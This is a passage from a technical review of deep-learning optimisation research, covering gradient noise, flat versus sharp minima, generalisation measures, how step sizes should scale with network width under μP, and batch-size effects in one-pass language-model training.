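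Their theory connects this behaviour to the difference between test and training loss. On average, that difference is about half the trace of the product of the Hessian and a matrix that measures how far the final weights move when one training example is replaced. The difference is small if the minimum is flat or if the solution barely depends on any single example. The second condition would explain how SGD can do better at a narrower minimum.

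Lan and colleagues bound the movement of the weights by two terms, and SGD's implicit penalty reduces only one of them. In a small regression problem with 40 training examples, explicitly penalising both terms gave a best test loss 14% lower than penalising only the one SGD already reduces. The proof assumes that steps are small and that each example has a small effect, so it explains this test more convincingly than it explains a large network near the edge of stability.

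### Changing the size while keeping the shape

The best evidence that the size of the noise matters comes from *Stochastic Gradient and Langevin Processes*, in which Cheng, Yin and colleagues added noise without changing its shape. At each update, they computed the gradients on two extra random batches and added a multiple of their difference to the ordinary update. This difference averages to zero and its covariance is a multiple of the covariance of SGD's noise, but its extreme values can be quite different from those of SGD's noise.

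They first trained a small convolutional network and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 epochs, with eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and five batch sizes from 32 to 512. Test accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of η/B. At a given η/B, accuracy did not depend noticeably on the step size or batch size.

They then added noise to runs that had little of it. In one set, the extra noise raised the covariance eightfold, as much as a step size eight times as large would have. In another, it gave batches of 256 and 512 as much noise as batches of 128. In both sets, accuracy rose to about the level of ordinary runs with the same covariance. The step size and the number of updates had not changed, so neither larger steps nor longer training can explain the improvement. But every run had noise of the same shape, so this experiment can't show whether noise of another shape would have worked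 as well.

### When more noise hurts

A higher temperature does not always help, even with unlimited training time. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied the temperature together with the size of the training set and the scale of initialisation, which they set by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear model. This is called the lazy regime. If the constant is small, the weights have to change substantially, and the network learns its own features of the images.

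They trained every network until the loss reached exactly zero, which happens once every example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. The networks classified MNIST digits as even or odd, and CIFAR-10 images as animals or other objects.

With 1,024 training images, the best results came from feature learning at a fixed fraction of the highest temperature at which training converged. In the lazy regime, more noise made the convolutional network less accurate on CIFAR-10. With more training images, accuracy first fell and then improved as the temperature rose. The fully connected network on MNIST did best at the highest temperatures.

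Sclocchi and colleagues explain these effects by how much the weights grow. Noise enlarges weights that are irrelevant to the task, so the useful ones must grow larger to outweigh them before the network fits every example. Training therefore takes longer and moves the weights further from where they started. In the lazy regime, noise begins to improve accuracy when it has moved the weights so far that the network stops behaving like a linear model. Reducing the output constant also takes a network out of the lazy regime, but it can improve accuracy in cases where more noise reduces it.

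The temperature at which noise starts to matter falls as the training set grows, in proportion to N^(−a). If the noise scale ηN/B determined this temperature, a would be 1, and if η/B alone did, a would be 0. The measured values were 0.5 to 0.6 in the lazy regime. In the feature-learning regime, they were 0.5 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 0.7 for a fully connected network on MNIST, and 0.9 for a fully connected network on CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents are uncertain by about 0.2, so 0.9 is compatible with the noise scale, but most of the other values are not. With a = 0.5, four times as much data halves this temperature, rather than reducing it to a quarter as it would if a were 1.

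## Whether flatness explains the test accuracy

Flatness can explain why noise and large steps often improve test accuracy only if they lead training to flatter minima and those minima do better on new data because they are flat. There is good evidence that step size and noise affect sharpness, most clearly at the edge of stability, where the step size limits how sharp a minimum training can reach. The evidence that flatness itself raises accuracy is much weaker. A larger step could lower sharpness and raise accuracy separately, in which case flat networks would tend to be accurate without flatness being the cause. In Keskar and colleagues' test, data augmentation closed the accuracy gap for two networks even though their large-batch minima stayed sharp, which suggests that accuracy can improve without flatter minima.

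### Same predictions, different curvature

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network's sharpness depends on how its weights are scaled. Its main argument is about networks with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so dividing the weights applied to that output by 10 cancels the change.

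Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x). It is trained on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is ½(output − 1)². The weights w₁ = w₂ = 1 fit the example exactly, as do w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, and both settings give the same output for every input.

At these minima, the curvature is w₂² for the first weight and w₁² for the second. When both weights are 1, both curvatures are 1. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 changes the curvatures to 0.01 and 100. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which also reflects how the two weights interact, rises from 2 to 100.01. A factor of 1,000 would raise it to about a million. Any ReLU network that does well on new data therefore has an arbitrarily sharp equivalent that does just as well.

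Other common measures have similar problems. In this example, the trace of the Hessian equals its largest eigenvalue, so it changes by the same amount. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Keskar and colleagues' box measure, with ε = 0.001, gives a sharpness of about 0.0008 at w₁ = w₂ = 1. At w₁ = 0.001 and w₂ = 1,000, the box is wide enough to bring w₁ to zero or double it, and the sharpness is about 50. *Flat Minima* instead defines flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. This region includes infinitely many rescaled networks, and its volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat.

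Dinh and colleagues could not show the same problem for the version of the box measure restricted to random directions, at least for ordinary ReLU networks. Keskar and colleagues had found that large-batch minima were sharper by that version too.

The argument proves that a sharp minimum can still have good test accuracy, but sharpness may still be useful for comparing the networks that training actually produces. Dinh and colleagues accept that the flatter minima found in earlier experiments tended to do better. Nothing in ordinary training favors the extreme rescalings, either. Full-batch descent can settle at w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1 only if its step size is below about 0.02, while the limit for the balanced weights is 1.

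### Measuring curvature against the regularisation

Smith and Le replied that curvature matters only in relation to the strength of regularisation. Their argument uses the Bayesian evidence for a model, which is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all the values its weights might have. Before training, each weight is assumed to follow a bell curve around zero. This has the same effect as adding an L2 penalty of ½rw² to the loss, where r is the regularisation coefficient. For a single weight, let C(w) be the total training loss plus this penalty. Then

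evidence = √(r/2π) × ∫ exp(−C(w)) dw

Most of the integral comes from weights near the minimum w₀, where C(w) is roughly C₀ + ½λ(w − w₀)². Here C₀ is the value at the minimum and λ is the curvature of C. The integral of exp(−½λ(w − w₀)²) is √(2π/λ), which gives

evidence ≈ exp(−C₀) × √(r/λ) = exp(−[C₀ + ½ ln(λ/r)])

With many weights, the term ½ ln(λ/r) becomes a sum over the eigenvalues of the Hessian. The evidence is therefore high when the minimum is deep and broad. The factor √(r/λ) is roughly the share of a weight's initially plausible values that also fit the data. If the curvature rises a hundredfold, this share falls tenfold, just as the weight must be specified ten times as precisely in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument.

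If we replace w with u = 10w, the curvature with respect to u is λ/100. The penalty ½rw² becomes ½(r/100)u², so its coefficient also falls by a factor of 100, and the ratio λ/r stays the same. Dividing the weight by 10 instead raises both numbers by a factor of 100, which also leaves the ratio unchanged. Smith and Le argue that rescaling the weights requires rescaling the coefficients too, because otherwise the model changes.

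The reply works if rescaling is a change of units, but engineers usually apply one fixed coefficient to all the weights. The weights 10 and 0.1 then have a penalty about 50 times as large as the weights 1 and 1, so they no longer minimise the regularised loss, and training pulls them back towards balance. The penalty also removes the sharp equivalent, but only if there is some regularisation. Without it, r is zero and ln(λ/r) has no finite value. Smith and Le used no regularisation in their main MNIST experiments on batch size, so the formula doesn't directly apply to them.

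Smith and Le caution that the formula above can give a different value for the evidence depending on how one describes the weights, although the exact evidence doesn't change. The formula replaces C(w) with a parabola, a step called the Laplace approximation. If one describes a weight by its cube, for example, the exact integral stays the same, but a parabola may fit the new curve better or worse.

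They also could not calculate the evidence for deep networks, which would require the Hessian for millions of weights. They calculated it for logistic regression on 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones. With the correct labels, the evidence was highest at the regularisation strength that gave the lowest test loss. With random labels, the evidence was always lower for the trained model than for guessing. These results support evidence as a predictor of performance on new data. But regularised logistic regression has only one minimum, so the results can't show whether the flatter of two minima performs better.

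### Ranking thousands of networks

Sharpness could still be a useful predictor of test accuracy even if the theory behind it is incomplete. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 possible predictors. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven training settings with three values each. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not determine the result. They compared each predictor with the difference between test and training error, which was nearly the same as the test error because training accuracy was above 99%.

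They scored each predictor by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs it ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Sharpness measures did best overall. To measure sharpness, they searched for the largest distance the weights could move in any direction with the training error staying at or below 10%, then divided the size of the weights by that distance. This measure scored 0.400, so it ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. A version that allows larger weights to move further scored 0.484, or about 74% of pairs.

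The next table gives the scores for networks that differ in only one setting. The column for that setting shows how well a simple rule scores, such as assuming that a larger step size is better. Dropout randomly switches off units during training.

| Setting that varies | Setting itself | Sharpness | Sharpness, shifts scaled to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.652 | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Step size | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.762 |
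| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.591 | 0.741 |
| Dropout | 0.969 | −0.359 | 0.148 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.816 | 0.824 |
| Width | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.269 |
| Training algorithm | −0.055 | 0.297 | 0.297 |

Sharpness predicted the effects of batch size and step size on test accuracy fairly well. However, batch size alone was a better predictor than either measure of sharpness, and step size alone was about as good. Sharpness may therefore predict accuracy well here because it reflects these settings, which could affect accuracy in some other way.

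To address this problem, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much sharpness reveals about which of two networks does better when up to two of the settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest values were 0.022 for the basic measure and 0.054 for the scaled one, compared with almost zero for a random predictor. The true answer with moderate random error added scored only 0.050 on the same test. So no pair of settings fully explained the connection between sharpness and accuracy, but this test can't rule out that three or more settings together did.

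Average scores can also hide complete failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures, most of them from *Fantastic Generalization Measures*, in 1.6 million comparisons. For every measure, there was at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures of this kind are fragile.

### Transformers and fine-tuned models

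In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger networks and with adaptive sharpness, a measure that avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. Adaptive sharpness lets each weight change by a fixed percentage of its own size. If both weights in the ReLU example can grow by 10%, the output for an input of 1 rises from 1 to 1.21 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so the sharpness is the same.

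Among 56 image Transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. When it was negative, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Other researchers had trained nearly all of these versions further on ImageNet, with varied settings. Sharpness did not predict the error on ordinary ImageNet images, but the sharper models did better on unusual images, such as sketches. Larger steps in the further training had made the models flatter but had also damaged features that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset.

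A comparison of 50 versions of the language model BERT comes closest to separating the effect of sharpness from the effects of the training settings, because the versions differed only in their random seed. On one set of difficult sentence pairs, their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%. The rank correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test set.

To check whether the size of the networks or datasets was responsible, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 Transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of altered images, flatter networks did better. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for another. The Transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within these groups. Larger step sizes went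 with lower sharpness in both kinds of network.

This pattern could explain why earlier studies found that sharpness predicts accuracy. If larger steps improve accuracy in an experiment, the flatter networks will also be more accurate. The correlation reverses if larger steps reduce accuracy, as they did for CLIP on unusual images.

The best definition of sharpness may also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a model that multiplies each input by the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute values of these products, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Both measures equal 1 for a solution with products 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four products are ½ instead, average-case sharpness rises to 2 and worst-case sharpness falls to ½, so which solution is flatter depends on the measure. Average-case sharpness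 is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness if all of them do. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing something about the correct answer.

### Lowering sharpness directly

Correlations can't show what lowering a particular network's sharpness would do. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tried several ways of lowering it. In most experiments they trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. They compared batch sizes of 100 and 5,000 and measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The networks had no batch normalisation unless stated otherwise.

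- **Step size.** Larger steps lowered sharpness at both batch sizes. They raised test accuracy for batches of 100, but for batches of 5,000 accuracy levelled off. Some large-batch and small-batch networks had similar sharpness, yet the small-batch ones were much more accurate.
- **Step size and batch size together.** Raising both by the same factor, with batches of 100, 200 and 500, lowered sharpness but left accuracy about the same.
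- **A penalty on sharpness.** Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights. It lowered sharpness at both batch sizes. Accuracy improved with small batches but fell slightly with large ones.
- **Dropout.** In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, switching off up to 20% of units improved accuracy. At 70%, the network was flatter still but less accurate.
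- **Batch normalisation.** At most step sizes, adding it hardly changed sharpness, yet it raised accuracy when steps were large and lowered it when they were small.

The experiment that raised step size and batch size together is particularly hard to reconcile with the flatness explanation. It kept the ratio η/B fixed, and test accuracy stayed the same, as the single-ratio view predicts, but sharpness changed considerably. If sharpness determined test accuracy, the flatter networks should have been more accurate.

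The other results are less conclusive. Switching off 70% of the units probably does harm unrelated to sharpness, which could hide a benefit from flatness. SAM is the most direct test, but its results depended on the network. With batch normalisation, it improved accuracy even with batches of 5,000, though Kaur and colleagues ran that experiment only once.

They also caution that their findings may not hold for other measures, such as the trace. This matters because full-batch descent restricts only the steepest direction, while gradient noise also restricts how many directions can be steep. A large-batch network could match a small-batch one on the largest eigenvalue and still be much sharper overall. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the largest eigenvalue doesn't explain accuracy, but weaker evidence against flatness in general.

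### Measuring sharpness against the predictions

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to defend the flatness explanation with a different measure of flatness. They divide the curvature of the loss by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to a change in its weights. If a weight becomes ten times as large, its curvature and its Fisher information both fall by a factor of 100, so their ratio stays the same. Smith and Le's argument relies on the same cancellation, but the Fisher information exists even without regularisation.

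For many weights, the measure is the trace of the inverse Fisher matrix times the Hessian. The full matrices are too large to calculate, so the experiments used estimates of their diagonal entries. These estimates still change somewhat when the weights are rescaled.

On MNIST, smaller batches gave lower values of the measure and higher test accuracy, as the theory predicts. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network trained for 30 epochs with batches of 128 gave these results:

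| Step size | Fisher-based sharpness | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 95,287 | 60.9% |

When the step size rose from 0.01 to 0.1, sharpness fell by three quarters and accuracy fell by almost 20 percentage points. The table reports only one run at each step size. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to unstable training, which kept the network from reaching a proper minimum. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that low sharpness can't identify a good network unless one already knows that training has converged.

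The batch-size results on CIFAR-10 have the same problem. Averaged over three runs at a step size of 0.01, batches of 128 gave 80.3% accuracy and batches of 32 gave 77.3%, although sharpness was three times as high with the larger batches. Ahmed and colleagues again suggest that the less accurate network had not converged.

The new measure also seems to add little to the old one. In all six combinations of dataset and batch size trained with SGD, it was roughly 430 to 500 times the ordinary trace of the Hessian, so ranking the networks by either measure gives the same order. The paper's theoretical bound on the difference between test and training loss is supposed to be tighter for flatter minima, but as printed it becomes looser as sharpness falls, so it does not support the claim.

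### When SGD prefers a sharp minimum

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* raises doubts about both parts of the flatness explanation. Its solvable model is a deep linear network, whose layers only multiply their inputs by matrices. In this model, SGD drifts towards the minima with the least gradient fluctuation. These are the flattest minima only if the random errors in the training labels are equally strong in every output and unrelated to each other.

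Near a minimum, sharpness (here the trace of the Hessian) is approximately the sum, over all outputs, of how strongly each output responds to the weights. Gradient fluctuation is a similar sum, but each output counts in proportion to the variance of its label errors. Suppose a network has two outputs whose responses, s₁ and s₂, must satisfy s₁ × s₂ = 1, so one can fall only if the other rises. The sharpness is s₁ + s₂, and its lowest value is 2, when both responses are 1.

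If the label errors have a variance of 1 in both outputs, the fluctuation equals the sharpness, s₁ + s₂, so SGD favours the flattest minimum. If the variance is 100 in the first output, the fluctuation is 100s₁ + s₂. This is 101 when s₁ = s₂ = 1, but 20 when s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 10. SGD therefore favours the second of these minima, although its sharpness is 10.1, about five times that of the flattest minimum.

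The exact solution for deep networks behaves similarly. In an example with two outputs and many layers, when one output's typical label error is much larger than the other's, the final sharpness exceeds its minimum by about the ratio of the two errors. In experiments, nonlinear networks, including a Transformer, also ended at sharper solutions as the label errors became more uneven.

In the linear model, the networks at all the minima multiply the training inputs by the same overall matrix. If those inputs vary in every direction, the networks also make the same predictions on new data. SGD can then move to a much sharper minimum without changing the test accuracy. Sharpness can also change without affecting accuracy in Dinh and colleagues' example, but here ordinary training reaches the sharp minimum by itself.

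The theory assumes small steps, so large steps might still override the preference for sharp minima. It also can't show that lower gradient fluctuation improves accuracy, because all its minima predict equally well. Novack and colleagues provide better evidence of this, as they improved large-batch accuracy by penalising large gradients on small groups of images. Kaur and colleagues found that SAM made their large-batch networks flatter but improved accuracy only in networks with batch normalisation. These experiments used different networks and datasets, but they suggest that differences between the examples' gradients are a more promising explanation than sharpness.

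## Choosing step sizes when comparing networks of different widths

Researchers comparing networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer) can train them all with the same step size or tune the step size for each. Neal and colleagues used the claim about step size and noise to justify tuning. In one of their experiments, tuning the step size for each network changed the conclusion.

### The experiment on 100 images

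Neal and colleagues wanted to know whether wider networks make less consistent predictions. They trained many networks on slightly different training sets and compared their outputs on the same new images. Variance is how much the networks' outputs differ from each other, and bias is how far their average output is from the correct one. If the correct output is 1 and two networks give 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.01, which add up to the mean squared error of 0.10. In 1992, Geman and colleagues claimed that adding hidden units lowers bias but raises variance.

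For each width, Neal and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 50 training sets resampled from the original data. They used the same step size for all widths on each full dataset, 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Variance fell as the networks became wider.

They then cut MNIST to 100 examples. With a step size of 0.01 at every width, variance fell and then rose as width increased. When they instead tuned the step size for each width on separate validation images, variance decreased with width.

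Neal and colleagues attribute the U-shaped curve to the step size of 0.01, which they say was good for some networks and bad for others. Because networks of different sizes have different loss surfaces and gradient noise, the researchers kept "optimality of step size" constant instead of the step size itself. They also cite the bias as evidence, since it fell steadily with width when the step sizes were tuned but not when the step size was fixed. A wider network can represent more functions, so its bias should be lower if training works equally well at every width.

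The tuned networks differ in step size as well as width, so the step size could cause part of the fall in variance. Tuning may also favour low variance directly, because variance is part of the error on the validation images. This would happen at every width, so it would create a downward trend only if wide networks gain more from tuning than narrow ones. The tuned curve shows the effect of widening a network and retuning it, which may differ from the effect of width alone.

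Still, the rise in variance at a fixed step size was probably not a general effect of width, since variance fell on the full datasets without separate tuning. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-Off for Generalization of Neural Networks* later found the opposite pattern, with variance rising and then falling as width increases, across several network designs, losses and datasets. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) also mentions an early hump in variance in some graphs.

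Neal and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 examples with full-batch gradient descent and with L-BFGS, a method that uses earlier gradients to estimate the curvature. With both methods, variance fell as width increased. Full-batch descent has no gradient noise, so variance can fall with width without a step size suited to the noise. The weakest version of the claim, that each network has its own best step size, would be enough to justify the tuning. These runs do not show why a step size of 0.01 worked badly for some widths with SGD. It could have been a poor match for the noise, too large for the curvature or too small to finish training.

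### What counts as the same step size

Keeping the step size fixed across widths is not a neutral choice, because its effect depends on the parameterisation, the rule that sets how weights and step sizes scale with width. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its n inputs. To stop this sum from growing with n, the standard scheme gives the weights an initial standard deviation proportional to 1/√n. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) scheme, named after a theory of very wide networks, gives the weights the same initial standard deviation at every width and divides the sum by √n.

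Both schemes can start from the same function, but the same step size changes that function by different amounts. In the NTK scheme, the division by √n makes the gradient for each weight √n times smaller and reduces the effect of any change in that weight by the same factor. A step of size η therefore has the same effect as a step of size η/n in the standard scheme. If n quadruples and the NTK step size stays the same, the equivalent standard step size falls to a quarter of its previous value. Two researchers using different schemes could therefore both keep the step size fixed as width changes and still run different experiments.

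Training time raises a similar problem. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) trained eight convolutional networks of each width on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. Wider networks learned faster and had higher variance, but at equal training accuracy they had lower variance.

### The normalised noise scale

In *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization*, Park and colleagues divide the noise scale g by the square of the typical initial weight to account for the size of the weights. The gradient has units of loss divided by weight, and multiplying it by the step size must give a change in weight, so the step size has units of weight squared divided by loss. If all the weights become ten times as large but the network still computes the same function, the step size must be 100 times as large to have the same effect.

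Let w be the widening factor, the number by which they multiply the width of every layer in a base network, and let σ₀ set the initial size of the weights. The normalised noise scale is

gw/σ₀² in the standard scheme, and g/σ₀² in the NTK scheme

Without batch normalisation, the value that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to w in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. In the standard scheme, the formula already includes the factor w, so the best g does not change with width. The table shows the consequences for a fixed training set.

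| Quantity | Standard scheme | NTK scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio η/B | Constant | Grows as w |
| Largest stable step size | Falls as 1/w | Constant |
| Largest batch size at the best ratio | Falls as 1/w | Falls as 1/w |

Test accuracy rose slowly as the noise increased, then dropped quickly above the best value. At a fixed normalised noise scale below that value, networks of different widths had very similar accuracy. Wider networks did better mainly because they could use more noise before accuracy dropped. Comparing widths at the same small normalised noise scale would therefore hide most of the benefit of width.

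Park and colleagues have no theory for why the best value grows with width, and the noise scale is poorly defined with batch normalisation. Even so, in residual networks with batch normalisation, the best step size at a fixed batch size rose with width in the NTK scheme. The trend was much weaker in convolutional networks, where wider networks did better over a broad range of step sizes and batch sizes. The main experiments used a constant step size and no other regularisation, but the rule also held in a smaller test on residual networks with dropout, label smoothing and data augmentation.

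### How long a constant step size works

In the standard scheme, the best ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, is constant across widths. With a fixed batch size, the same step size can therefore stay near its best value as the network grows, until the stability limit falls below it. Suppose the best ratio is 0.001 and the largest stable step size for the base network is 0.064. With batches of 16, the best step size is 0.016. The stability limit falls to this value when the network is four times as wide. Beyond that width, keeping the best ratio requires both a smaller batch and a smaller step.

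The smallest possible batch is one example, and at that size the best amount of noise requires a step size of 0.001 here. The largest stable step size falls to 0.001 at 64 times the original width, so in still wider networks no stable step size gives enough noise. Park and colleagues suggest that test accuracy would then stop improving with width unless other regularisation made up for the missing noise. They did not train networks wide enough to test this, but they reached the stability limit. Their widest residual networks often failed at a step size of 0.0025, so they halved it.

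Neal and colleagues used the standard initialisation, with variance inversely proportional to width. If Park and colleagues' rule had held on the 100 examples, a single step size should have suited all widths up to the stability limit, provided the batch size was the same. The U-shaped curve suggests either that the wider networks had passed the limit or that the rule does not extend to such a small dataset. The results on full MNIST do not conflict with the rule, because one step size was enough to give falling variance.

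Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* that the stability limit depends on the loss function. A network's output is a sum over n hidden units. One step of size η changes each output weight in proportion to η times its unit's signal, so the output changes by about η × n. With a squared-error loss, a large change in the output produces a large error, which makes the next step larger still. To prevent this, η must fall as 1/n.

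Cross-entropy converts the outputs into probabilities, so the error it sends back stays bounded even when the outputs are huge. The next limit on the step size comes from the hidden layers. The gradient for a hidden layer includes the output weights, which have a typical size of 1/√n. Summed over the layer's n inputs, one step therefore changes a hidden unit's signal by about η × n × 1/√n = η√n, so the step size only has to fall as 1/√n. With one hidden layer, the limit stays constant because the data fixes the number of inputs to that layer, whatever the network's width.

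Haas and colleagues confirmed these limits in fully connected networks up to 16,384 units wide. In the earlier example, if the limit falls as 1/√w, a step size of 0.016 remains stable up to 16 times the original width instead of four. Park and colleagues had measured a limit close to 1/w for convolutional and residual networks, but found the pattern less clear for networks with two fully connected hidden layers.

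In Haas and colleagues' experiments, the best step size was often close to the stability limit, so, like the limit, it fell as width increased. Park and colleagues found a constant best step size. The results probably differ because Park and colleagues trained for a long time and looked for the best test accuracy, while Haas and colleagues mostly compared training error or training loss. In noise-dominated training, the best step size for test accuracy can be well below the stability limit.

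### Transferring a step size from a small network

Yang and Hu introduced maximal update parameterisation, or μP, in 2021. It sets each layer's initial weights and step size according to the network's width, so that an update changes the layer's signals by about the same amount at every width. An engineer can then find a good step size on a small network and use it for a large one instead of tuning each separately. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Noci and colleagues found that sharpness also stays consistent across widths under μP, which would keep the stability limit the same.

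Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, was the first to prove that the best step size under μP converges to a nonzero constant as the width n grows. The proof covers deep linear networks in which only the hidden layers learn. In this setting, μP differs from the standard scheme only in the last layer, whose initial weights have a variance of 1/n² instead of 1/n. Their typical size is then 1/n, so one step with step size η changes a hidden unit's signal by about η × n × 1/n = η at any width.

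Let y be the correct output for a single training example, L the number of hidden layers that learn and k the average squared input value. In a very wide network, the output starts near zero, and one step of size η raises it to about ηLky. The best step size for the first update is therefore η = 1/(Lk), which brings the output to about y and does not depend on width. For L = 4 and k = 1, it is 0.25. At finite width n, the best step size differs from 1/(Lk) by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Under the standard scheme, the best step size instead falls towards zero as width grows.

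Hayou's proof uses full-batch gradient descent and defines the best step size as the one with the lowest training loss after a given number of updates. A step size can therefore transfer across widths even when there is no gradient noise to match between them. The proof does not show whether that step size also gives the best test accuracy.

Much of μP's advantage in practice may come from the embedding layer. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) trained language models of up to about a billion parameters with AdamW, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Their version of the standard scheme already divides every layer's step size by the width. It differs from μP in four other ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of these differences.

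The most important difference was the step size of the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Hidden layers need smaller steps as they widen because they add up more inputs, but a lookup doesn't add up inputs. At a width of 2,048, the standard scheme reduces the embedding layer's step size to a sixteenth of its value at 128. The reduction slowed learning and made training unstable. Removing it made the standard scheme transfer step sizes about as well as μP. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each setting only once and kept the depth fixed, but they found a similar effect for the first layer of convolutional networks on CIFAR-100.

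A step size does not always transfer between networks of different widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that transfer works mainly early in training, and that longer runs need adjusted weight decay. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies μP to networks for particle physics, reports clear instability when transferring the step size to large networks. It also states that regularisation settings generally do not transfer. On small datasets, gradient noise can act as regularisation, so a step size that transfers well for training loss may give a wide network too little or too much noise for the best test accuracy.

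*LpWM* (2026) uses μP to solve the same design problem that Neal and colleagues faced. It compares models that predict how an environment will change, with internal representations of 384 to 4,096 numbers. A single step size could make some widths look worse only because they trained badly, so the researchers used μP as an experimental control rather than to save tuning. They found that step sizes usually transferred across widths. Using μP gives experimenters less freedom to favour one network than tuning every width does, but the comparison is fair only at widths where the transferred step size is close to the best one.

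## Whether the claim holds for language models trained in one pass

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers have often trained these models on so much text that each passage comes up about once during training. Researchers call this online learning, as opposed to offline learning, which makes repeated passes over a fixed dataset.

Most of the experiments on image networks made repeated passes over the same data. The networks could fit nearly all their training examples, and noise seemed to help by affecting which fit they reached. In a single pass, every batch is new to the network, so the batch's loss and average gradient before the update are unbiased estimates of the test loss and its gradient. This leaves little gap between training and test loss for noise to reduce, so noise may affect only the speed of training.

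Noise could still help, because the loss has many minima and some may be better than others. Regularisation can also be useful without repeated data. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues found in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2024) that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss of an image network trained online.

### The golden path

Vyas and colleagues compared online and offline training for several networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and cut the data to 50,000 images for the offline runs. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on web text, and cut the data to about 100 million tokens for the offline runs. They also used ImageNet, but the "online" runs there made ten passes over altered copies of the images.

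Vyas and colleagues compared batch sizes at equal numbers of updates. In offline training, large batches led at first but levelled off at a higher test loss than small batches. In online training, larger batches consistently gave lower loss. This is weak evidence on its own, because the larger batches also supplied more new data. When they plotted the CIFAR-5m results against the number of images seen, the larger batches did worse.

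Their explanation is that online SGD follows a noisy version of the "golden path", their name for the path that gradient descent would take without noise. The alternative is a "fork in the road", where noise would lead the network to learn a different function.

A simple version of the claim has been proved for a quadratic loss with noise of constant strength. In one example, the loss is ½x², x starts at 1, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient noise has variance 5/B, where B is the batch size. After ten updates, the average value of x is 0.349 at every batch size. The expected loss is 0.176 for B = 1, 0.090 for B = 4 and 0.061 without noise, so noise raises the expected loss without changing the average path.

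Real networks don't have quadratic losses, so Vyas and colleagues tested the idea by changing the batch size during training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, then switched to 512 at the same step size. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the loss curve of a run that used 512 throughout, shifted in time. In a separate run, switching from 512 to 64 raised the loss at once, and the loss then followed the small-batch curve, also shifted in time.

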